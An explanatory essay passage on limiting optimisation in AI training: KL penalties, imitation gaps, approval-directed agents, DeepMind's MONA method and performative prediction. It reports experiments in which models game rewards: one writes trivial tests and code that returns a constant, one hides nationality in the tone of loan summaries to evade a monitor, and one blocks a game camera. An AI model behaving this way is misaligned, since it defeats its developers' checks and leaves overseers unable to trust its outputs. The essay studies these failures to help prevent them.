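To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and scored another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed in every test except Starling's scores for random tokens, where one plot contained an outlier but another showed no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the imitator and raise the average reward by less than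 0.03.

The second theorem implies that light tails should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the assumption of independence fails. They give an example in which the reward model errs only on mediocre answers and is right on average even there. The highest scores still go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers, so hard optimisation gains nothing. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. Tests of two small models, published in 2024, are weak evidence about the tails of current reward models, but the point about independence doesn't depend on them.

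### Reasoning models and pass-or-fail rewards

One way to rule out heavy tails is to use a bounded reward. In much of the training that teaches models to reason, the model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the final answer and returns a pass or a fail.

Researchers disagree about whether such training still needs the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, includes it, while some newer work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, is one example. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a reasoning model will move far from its starting point anyway. The training objective in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)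 still contains the penalty. These papers don't establish what the largest companies do with their own models.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training models to answer spatial questions from visual input easily collapsed without the penalty. A β of just 0.0001 prevented this, though the researchers thought the effect might be specific to their task. Even with the penalty, models still exploited the reward. Some answers left the reasoning section empty and gave only a result. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers included extra empty reasoning sections.

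With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, many policies earn the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same passing answer. The penalty determines which of them to prefer. All passing answers get the same factor exp(1/β), so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model. As β shrinks, the solution approaches the base model with the failures filtered out.

This also restores the cap that the penalty lacked in the flood example. If a share f of the base model's answers pass, the solution multiplies the probability of each passing answer by

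exp(1/β) / (f · exp(1/β) + 1 − f)

which is always less than 1/f. In the limit it is a quantilizer with q = f. Suppose the base model passes a test a tenth of the time, and once in a million attempts it passes by a trick that fools the checker. The ideal trained model uses the trick at most once in 100,000 attempts. Without the penalty, the objective is equally satisfied by a model that uses the trick every time. On a hard problem the cap is loose, since a pass rate of one in a thousand allows a thousandfold increase. Real training also only approximates the ideal solution, and with a β as small as 0.0001 there is little to pull it there.

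### When the imitator is only a guess at the person

Staying close to the base model may not be safe, because the model only approximates the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable agent could exploit the difference. They assume, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest, that achieving a nearly maximal score on an imperfect reward is likely to be bad. They then ask whether a KL limit would prevent the agent from reaching such a score.

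An agent can be close in KL divergence to an imitator that is itself close to the people it imitates, and still be far from those people. Suppose no engineer would propose dynamiting the levee, but a model of engineers gives that proposal a probability of one in a thousand. The engineers are then only 0.001 nats from the model. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes proposes something they never would. Training an imitator keeps the engineers' divergence from the model small, but safety depends on the agent's divergence from the engineers.

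A careful imitator has to leave such chances open. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be generating the demonstrators' actions. It initially weights each program by 2^(−length), so that simpler explanations count for more, and updates the weights as it observes more behaviour. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

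Now suppose something happens that has never happened before, such as a flood in August. For every program that predicts the engineers well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the first August flood and then does whatever maximises the reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either. The only mark against the second is its extra length:

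Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v·ξ) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies its argument, E is the new event, and U is the reward function. The third term specifies the product of the reward level v that the agent aims for and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible actions.

The imitator must therefore give the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), so an agent that switches to it diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits. If the extra instructions took only 30 bits, the imitator would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a billion, and switching would add at most 21 nats of divergence. The switch would add this only once, however long the agent went on maximising reward afterwards. The agent could also imitate the engineers perfectly while it waited for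 the event, which would leave all of its permitted divergence available for the switch.

The limit doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because more of the simple events have then already occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that large round numbers have short descriptions. However many days have passed, a very short program can specify some later day, such as day 10^100.

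That example also shows a weakness in the result. The proof allows the simple event to lie at any point in the future, and a system that runs for ten years will never reach day 10^100. The practical claim is that simple but unprecedented things keep happening on ordinary timescales. The researchers cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets. This seems plausible for an agent acting in the open world, but less so for one that answers routine questions.

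Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If an agent maximises reward within a limit on this distance from its base, it makes only the highest-reward actions more likely, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted person. These can include actions the base would never take, which a limit on KL divergence would rule out. With the 1,000 plans and a limit of 0.1, the agent moves a tenth of the total probability from ordinary plans to the exploit, for an average true value of about −5.3. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is much safer, but its total variation distance from the engineers is 0.9, nine times that limit.

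### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether something similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an openly available base model, wrote the student's lines. The agent, which also used Mixtral as its base, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

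The researchers first tried the standard per-token penalty but couldn't find a setting that worked. The agent either found a strategy whose high reward outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more silent turns into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because the base model predicts more silence once a transcript consists of it. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence with moderate success.

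GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing after a student remarks, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the model imitates.

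Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same did not make silence less common, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, and developers should watch the total divergence.

The experiment supports part of the theory. An imitator allows some simple behaviour that people don't show, and an agent can find that behaviour and keep it up while diverging little from the imitator. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. The condescending silence the agent learned is also very different from the loss of control that the theory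 is about.

### An imitator that asks for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives an action no more probability than is justified. This imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studies imitation in a world that never resets, so a mistake can have permanent effects.

This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the person's behaviour. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose the only options are a levee and a pumping station, and three explanations give the levee 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and so give the pumping station 50, 40 and 30 per cent. The imitator proposes the levee with a probability of 50 per cent and the pumping station with a probability of 30 per cent, and in the remaining 20 per cent of cases it asks a person what to do.

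If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. The ratio π(x)/p(x) in the KL formula is therefore at least as large with the imitator as with the person, so an agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. If the person would never dynamite the levee, the imitator assigns that action zero probability, and the agent must too. Designers can make it as likely as they wish that the set contains the true explanation by including enough explanations.

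The drawback is that the system may stop and wait for an answer, and a larger set means more disagreement and more questions. The questions become rarer over time. If the imitator asks with probability h_t at step t, the sum of h_t³ over all time is finite. This rules out asking 1 per cent of the time for ever, but it would allow h_t = 1/√t, which gives about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the questions would never stop. People would have to stay available and know the answers in exactly those situations that nobody has met before.

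Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss the explanation that matters. They also expect this imitator to limit how far an agent can surpass people, and hope only for performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic.

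Even a perfect version would guarantee only that the agent stays close to the person in KL divergence. This rules out anything the person would never do, but an agent 2.30 nats away could still take an action one time in five that the person takes one time in a million.

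## Rewarding each step by approval instead of results

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a system close to what people already do. Another way to restrain a system is to limit what it is rewarded for. The town could let its flood planner propose anything and reward each proposal by how sensible an experienced engineer finds it, regardless of whether the town later floods.

### An agent guided by its overseer's approval

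In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an "approval-directed agent". He imagined a person, Hugh, who oversees an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Unlike a program that aims to win at chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur can play. But judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. If Hugh is an engineer, he may never have thought of an upstream storage basin, yet he could see its merits once Arthur described it, whereas a quantilizer would hardly ever propose one.

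Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do relatively little harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, Arthur becomes a careless assistant. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from people who might correct it. Approval also commits people to very little in advance, because Hugh can change his mind about what is good, approve changes to Arthur's design, or hand over to a wiser overseer. However, a bad overseer could approve bad changes.

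The ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur still expects 0.99 for crossing but 0.999 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

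One commenter objected that if Arthur searches through every possible sequence of actions, it will find one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. A defender replied that this happens only if Arthur searches over whole sequences instead of looking for single actions that Hugh would approve, and that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process generates the proposals. In the longer term, Christiano hoped to start with a weak agent and an ordinary human overseer, then strengthen both together. That plan depends on the overseer staying smarter than the agent, which is hard to guarantee.

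### What makes an agent myopic

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defined a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it has been given and ignores long-term consequences. Abram Demski gave a more formal definition, using f_n(i) for the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. An agent that maximises its total reward has f_n(i) = 1 for every i, while a fully myopic agent has f_n(n) = 1 and gives every other reward a weight of zero.

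Such an agent can work against itself, like the flood planner that skips maintenance to pay for this year's pumps. No single set of reward weights would explain its decisions across different years.

For safety, Hubinger wanted a stricter condition, that the score should depend on the agent's output directly, not through its consequences. Otherwise, even a fully myopic forecaster could choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Demski pointed out that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on its expected effect on the world.

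Hugh's ratings depend partly on the results he expects, because a good engineer rates a flood plan by thinking about floods. But Arthur's reward depends only on Hugh's forecast. If Hugh rates a levee at 0.9, Arthur gets 0.9 whether or not the levee holds. Hugh's foresight can therefore shape Arthur's behaviour even though Arthur gets no credit for later effects.

### How MONA works

In January 2025 a team at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose the action a_i in situation s_i that maximises

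r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ · r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² · r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Purely myopic training keeps only the first term, r(s_i, a_i). MONA adds approval to it:

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can put great effort into this estimate, and may even commission a research project, but must not use the actual results of the agent's action. To train a neural network this way, developers record whole episodes, cut them into single steps, and update the network on each step's own reward.

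Suppose the flood planner first chooses where to put a river gauge, and a year later writes a plan that the town scores by the gauge's readings. The gauge could go at the bridge or in a sheltered backwater where the water barely moves. The engineer slightly prefers the bridge but doesn't notice that the backwater would make any plan look successful. With invented numbers, and no discounting of later rewards:

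| Site | Engineer's rating of the site | Best score for the later plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Backwater | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training credits the choice of site with both rewards, so the planner learns to put the gauge in the backwater. MONA credits that choice only with the engineer's rating, so the planner chooses the bridge and then has to write a good plan to score well. The engineer never has to detect the trick. But if the backwater had looked slightly better, perhaps because it was easier to reach, a planner trained with MONA would have chosen it too and benefited from it a year later.

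Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent may therefore still gain by misleading its overseer about the present step.

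MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval equals the total reward an expert would collect from the next situation onwards. In each situation, MONA then takes the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning implies that this earns at least as much expected reward as the expert does. If the expert is perfect, MONA is also optimal.

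These results assume that approval is accurate, and they measure success by the reward the designers specified. They also don't extend to strategies that no overseer understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move from MONA.

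### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for each problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

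The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have affected what the model explored and learned.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting its own tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. This program was also shorter than one that sorts, so it avoided some of the length penalty. Later in training, the model usually wrote programs that returned a constant.

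MONA used the same scores but didn't pass the reward for the code back to the choice of tests. The model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that it hadn't written. For the sorting problem, its code just sorted the list.

This comparison is fair because ordinary training also scored the tests. Under ordinary training, the model could still earn more reward later by making the tests easy, so scoring each step is not enough by itself.

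### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The second experiment used invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The same kind of model summarised each application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers made nationality tempting to use. They first marked applications for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, then reversed a random 30 per cent of these decisions. Finally they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. The model got +1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. Without nationality, the best possible average was

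0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while a model that used nationality could score 1.

Over five runs, ordinary training produced scores well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model was signalling nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries, a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions.

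The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationality made no difference. It lost as much as 0.6 points of measured reward, but only because it did not use information its designers wanted it to ignore.

The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Arditi and colleagues later reported similar encoding in a version of the task without a monitor. Keeping a monitor out of the training rewards may therefore not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable.

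### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move, and the game lasts at most 50 moves. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The approval came from an agent that already played as intended, sometimes with random noise added. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't block the camera. It blocked the camera more often at longer horizons. Noisier approval made the agent less competent at short horizons, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any cheating. In practice, developers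 wouldn't know which horizon that was.

In another test, the researchers started with a neural network that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop. So the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original results using data released by Farquhar and colleagues, but did not repeat their full neural-network training. He then replaced the accurate approval with a learned overseer built from two simple classifiers, which estimated the likelihood that an action was part of intended play or cheating.

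| Training | Cheated | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row offers little reassurance, because an agent that usually fails at the whole game has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. More training might have made the agent competent or taught it to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and also warns that the learned overseer is itself a proxy that an agent could exploit.

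In all three original tasks, MONA gave up only reward that the designers didn't want the agent to earn. None of the tasks contained a good strategy that the overseer couldn't recognise, so we can't use them to estimate how much useful originality an agent would lose under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues worry about that loss with more capable systems.

They also report a fourth, inconclusive experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the prize more highly in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this, and sometimes even hid their spending limits in their opening bids, but they always drifted back to competing. MONA agents competed from the start. Ordinary training evidently doesn't always settle on a profitable trick, though the researchers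 attribute this failure to problems with the learning set-up.

### Letting results back in

Developers may want to improve the approval by checking what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using the resulting reward as approval. The model being trained couldn't cooperate with its own later self, but it soon learned to manipulate the frozen copy by writing summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality.

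Under the safest kind of approval, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive because it rules out any plan the overseer couldn't complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect a slightly looser rule to be right in many cases. Under this rule, the overseer predicts how useful the action is, assuming the agent will continue the task, but doesn't watch what the agent does next.

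An overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. On the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to use that method. The overseer would then approve the summary for the wrong reason. If the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

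The same trade-off affects the flood planner. If the engineer waits ten years to see which plans worked, the ratings will be more accurate about levees, but they will also reward any plan that made the measured damage small, including the one with the gauge in the backwater.

### The trouble with long steps

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can also earn reward by flattering the user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are often easier to detect than those spread over many steps, but they call this a pragmatic argument, not a proof.

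In the 2026 paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, researchers trained a model on a reward model's score for each reply. Its results on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. The model had learned habits such as asking several questions in one reply. Training on whole conversations gave similar curves and some of the same habits. This doesn't contradict MONA, but it shows that whoever supplies the approval still has a lot of work to do.

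Developers also have to decide what counts as a step. If one step is "write the entire flood plan", the engineer has to judge hundreds of pages, any of which could hide an exploit. A single sentence is easy to read but hard to judge without knowing where the plan is going. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it, with a margin for safety. They don't know how short steps would have to be for strongly superhuman systems.

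Short horizons don't guarantee safety. An action may earn high approval for good reasons and still happen to set up a later exploit. Farquhar and colleagues think finding an exploit by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. This seems reasonable, since exploits that look good over a long period are usually hard to find. Looking further ahead also doesn't reliably increase total reward. In one small example, an agent that considers one step earns 91 points, while one that considers two steps earns −91.

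In January 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it for the systems of the time, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought developers could still detect and fix most exploits before they caused catastrophic harm. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems where that would no longer be true.

### Can short-sighted reasoners make far-reaching plans?

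An objection attributed to Yudkowsky applies whatever the size of the steps. If an AI's plans reliably have particular effects far in the future, something must have reasoned about those effects. Dividing the work among many short-sighted reasoners doesn't change this. Either some of them are actually far-sighted, or together they form a far-sighted reasoner, and in both cases the far-sighted reasoner will be dangerous.

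Hubinger replied that a myopic system can reason about distant effects in the same way as any other system, by deduction, prediction and search. The important difference is its reason for doing so. A planner that wants only this afternoon's approval may need to forecast the river for the next thirty years because the engineer will ask about it, but it has no reason to sacrifice any of today's approval to change what happens in those years. Hubinger cared about myopia because he thought it would prevent a specific kind of deception, in which a system behaves well now so that it can pursue its own aims later.

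His main example was a system that imitates an imaginary hierarchy of people. A person at the top answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. The imitator aims only to give the answer the hierarchy would give, but that answer could be a plan for the next century. Nobody could run such a hierarchy directly, so he wanted to imitate it. He thought the imitator was probably safe but not capable enough, and that stronger myopic objectives would be needed.

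A commenter arguing from their understanding of Yudkowsky's position compared this to a perpetual motion machine with extra gears, which make the impossible step harder to find but don't remove it. A faithful imitator would deceive people in any situation where the hierarchy would, and an imitator too poor to reproduce the deception is probably also too poor to reproduce the useful planning. In the commenter's view, both the deception and the planning come from reasoning about how to achieve results, and a simple rule like myopia can't separate them.

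Hubinger agreed that an imitator of something deceptive would be deceptive, so he proposed imitating something that isn't. Another participant asked what would happen if the model were a trusted and clever man called Bob, copied in software and run a million times faster. Yudkowsky reportedly answered that nobody will have a copy that faithful until long after the world has otherwise ended, and that imperfect copies, scaled up to do vast amounts of work, would kill everyone.

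Hubinger accepted this as a criticism of plain imitation, since a system that behaves like Bob during training might have quite different aims. He wanted a system that aims to imitate a safe process, and he claimed that some fairly simple kinds of agent would do this safely. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the usual pressure to gather resources disappears when an agent's objective concerns its history of actions and observations, not the state of the world. He conceded that the agent must also keep the same idea of what its output is, whatever else it learns. If it came to regard its output as the contents of certain memory chips, for example, its objective would again concern part of the world.

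The objection is correct that the foresight has to come from somewhere. In MONA much of it comes from the overseer, which is why a move like Move 37 is out of reach. But a system that reasons about distant effects need not be trying to bring them about. A planner can forecast a flood in 2050 just to answer a question about it. The objection holds only if, in systems capable enough to matter, good long-range reasoning always comes with long-range aims.

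Hubinger's reply also doesn't address the possibility that a system that wants today's approval could still tell the engineer something false to raise its rating. He acknowledged a similar problem with one of his own proposals. He expected it to over-optimise human approval in unsafe ways, but considered that less serious than deception aimed at the future.

Defenders of the objection would need to show that agents trained only on single-step rewards start to give up present approval for later influence as they get better at planning. Its critics would need to show that this doesn't happen even in agents that plan better than their overseers, and that training can reliably produce an agent that aims at the present step's score. They would also need a source of approval that is safe and capable enough to be worth satisfying. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA only removes the incentive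 that training would otherwise provide, and that a model could still pursue long-term exploits for other reasons.

One possible test is to offer a myopically trained agent an action that earns it slightly less approval now but gives it control over later ratings, and to repeat the offer with increasingly capable agents. The language-model experiments with MONA come close to this, but they had only two steps and didn't require long-range planning.

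## Predictors whose forecasts change what happens

A system that only makes forecasts might seem to avoid the dangers of a global objective, because its job is to match the world and not to alter it. But people read forecasts and act on them. Suppose a firm serves many river towns, and for each one it publishes the chance p that most households in the low-lying quarter will move out within a year. A high figure frightens people into selling. With invented numbers, the actual chance is

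q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

so a forecast of zero leaves a 20 per cent chance that they go, and a forecast of certainty raises it to 80 per cent.

The firm could set its forecast each year to the actual chance from the year before. If it starts at 0.9, the actual chance turns out to be 0.74. It publishes 0.74 the next year, and the chance falls to 0.644. It then publishes 0.644, and the chance falls to 0.586. The forecasts eventually settle at 0.5, where the forecast equals the chance.

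Now suppose the system instead chooses whatever forecast will give the smallest expected squared error. Counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, this error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's actual probability. The second measures how uncertain the event itself is, and a forecaster that can influence the event can reduce that uncertainty too.

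| Forecast | Actual chance | Wrong about the chance by | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The system reports 0 or 1. The only accurate forecast has the highest expected error, because it leaves the event as unpredictable as a coin toss. A forecast that keeps most of these quarters inhabited also gets the same score as one that empties most of them.

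### Fitting the map to the territory

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas someone with an unmet desire tries to change the world. In *Partial Agency*, a 2019 essay, Abram Demski asked how anyone can optimise in only one of these directions. A forecaster should reduce its error only by changing its predictions, not by changing the world. He called this partial agency, meaning that a system optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others, while a full agent would use them all.

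Demski had expected attempts to engineer partial agency to fail, because they would have to resist an immense pressure towards full agency. In the essay he tentatively proposed instead that learning usually produces partial agency. To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time, which tends to divide its experience into episodes that the training treats separately.

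His main example is supervised learning, which trains a network on questions paired with correct answers. Suppose the firm's system forecasts how many households will leave the quarter this year, then how busy its streets will be next year. With invented numbers, if the first answer is honest, both answers have an error of 0.25. An alarming first answer has an error of 0.30, but it empties the quarter, and because empty streets are easy to forecast, the second error falls to 0.05.

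The alarming strategy has a total error of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the honest one. Reinforcement learning that credits the first answer with later results would therefore teach the system to raise the alarm. Supervised learning teaches it to give the honest answer, because it adjusts the first answer using only that answer's error.

Demski argued that the second success strengthens all the parts of the network that forecast empty streets, not just those that raised the alarm. A part that gives an honest forecast on the first question and then forecasts empty streets on the second has a total error of only 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Such parts grow stronger relative to those that raise the alarm, until the alarm is too weak to empty the quarter. He admitted that this could fail if the same parts happened to both raise the alarm and forecast the empty streets.

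One commenter suggested that training might instead produce a network with a goal of its own, such as lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its error. A capable enough network could output text that exploits a fault in the computer and overwrites that number. Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because training should favour goals that are simple to specify, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. The first replied that, with enough training on varied questions, networks with simple goals would eventually do worse than one that aimed to lower its recorded error.

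Demski did not claim to have ruled this out. If one coherent part of the network does all the planning, it has no free riders to compete with. His argument is about what the training rewards, and the trained network's goals may be different.

The protection also depends on how developers choose between finished systems. Suppose the firm runs one version that reports 0.5 in some towns and another that reports 1 in others, then keeps the version with the lower average error. It will keep the second version, which empties the quarters. Even if both versions were trained only by supervised learning, the firm's choice rewards the second for influencing the outcome.

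### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski (2019) followed the essay with a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that forecasts whatever its users ask about. Its makers intend it only to be accurate, and the story explores how it might still produce self-fulfilling prophecies, forecasts that come true because people hear them. An engineer in the story argues that the machine doesn't treat its answer as separate from the observation it expects, so it makes little sense to describe the machine as estimating how likely the observation is given the answer.

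One reader felt that a late scene, in which the machine deliberately influences people's personalities and accepts some extra error in the short term, contradicted the rest of the story. The objection is fair if the machine learned as Demski's essay describes, since supervised learning would penalise the extra error without rewarding the later benefit.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) imagined a machine that models the Predict-O-Matic like any other object in the world and doesn't recognise that the object's forecasts are its own. The follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that this may not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. Even without modelling its own workings in detail, the machine might have a rough outside view of itself, such as a belief that a very good forecaster exists.

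For example, the firm's system might learn that townspeople tend to do what a well-known bulletin says they will do. It can then expect people to leave because the bulletin will say so, without knowing that it writes the bulletin. The system can therefore still make self-fulfilling forecasts even if its identity is hidden from it.

### When several forecasts are accurate

In the towns example only one forecast is accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the chance of a run is

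q(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate if the newspaper publishes it. Mathematicians call them fixed points.

A system that keeps correcting its forecast ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. A first guess of 0.55 leads to a bank that is probably safe, and a first guess of 0.65 leads to one that probably fails. The system isn't aiming at either result. Both final forecasts are accurate and have an expected squared error of 0.09, so neither standard favors the safe bank.

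Choosing the forecast with the smallest expected error makes matters worse. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of one is 94.6 per cent, so the expected error is 0.054. If it announces that a run is impossible, the chance is 8.1 per cent, so the expected error is 0.081. A predictor that minimises error globally would therefore announce the run and very probably cause it.

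### What retraining leads to

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a lender charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data after people respond to the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. They distinguish two kinds of success:

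- A model is performatively optimal if it minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), so that its influence on the data counts.
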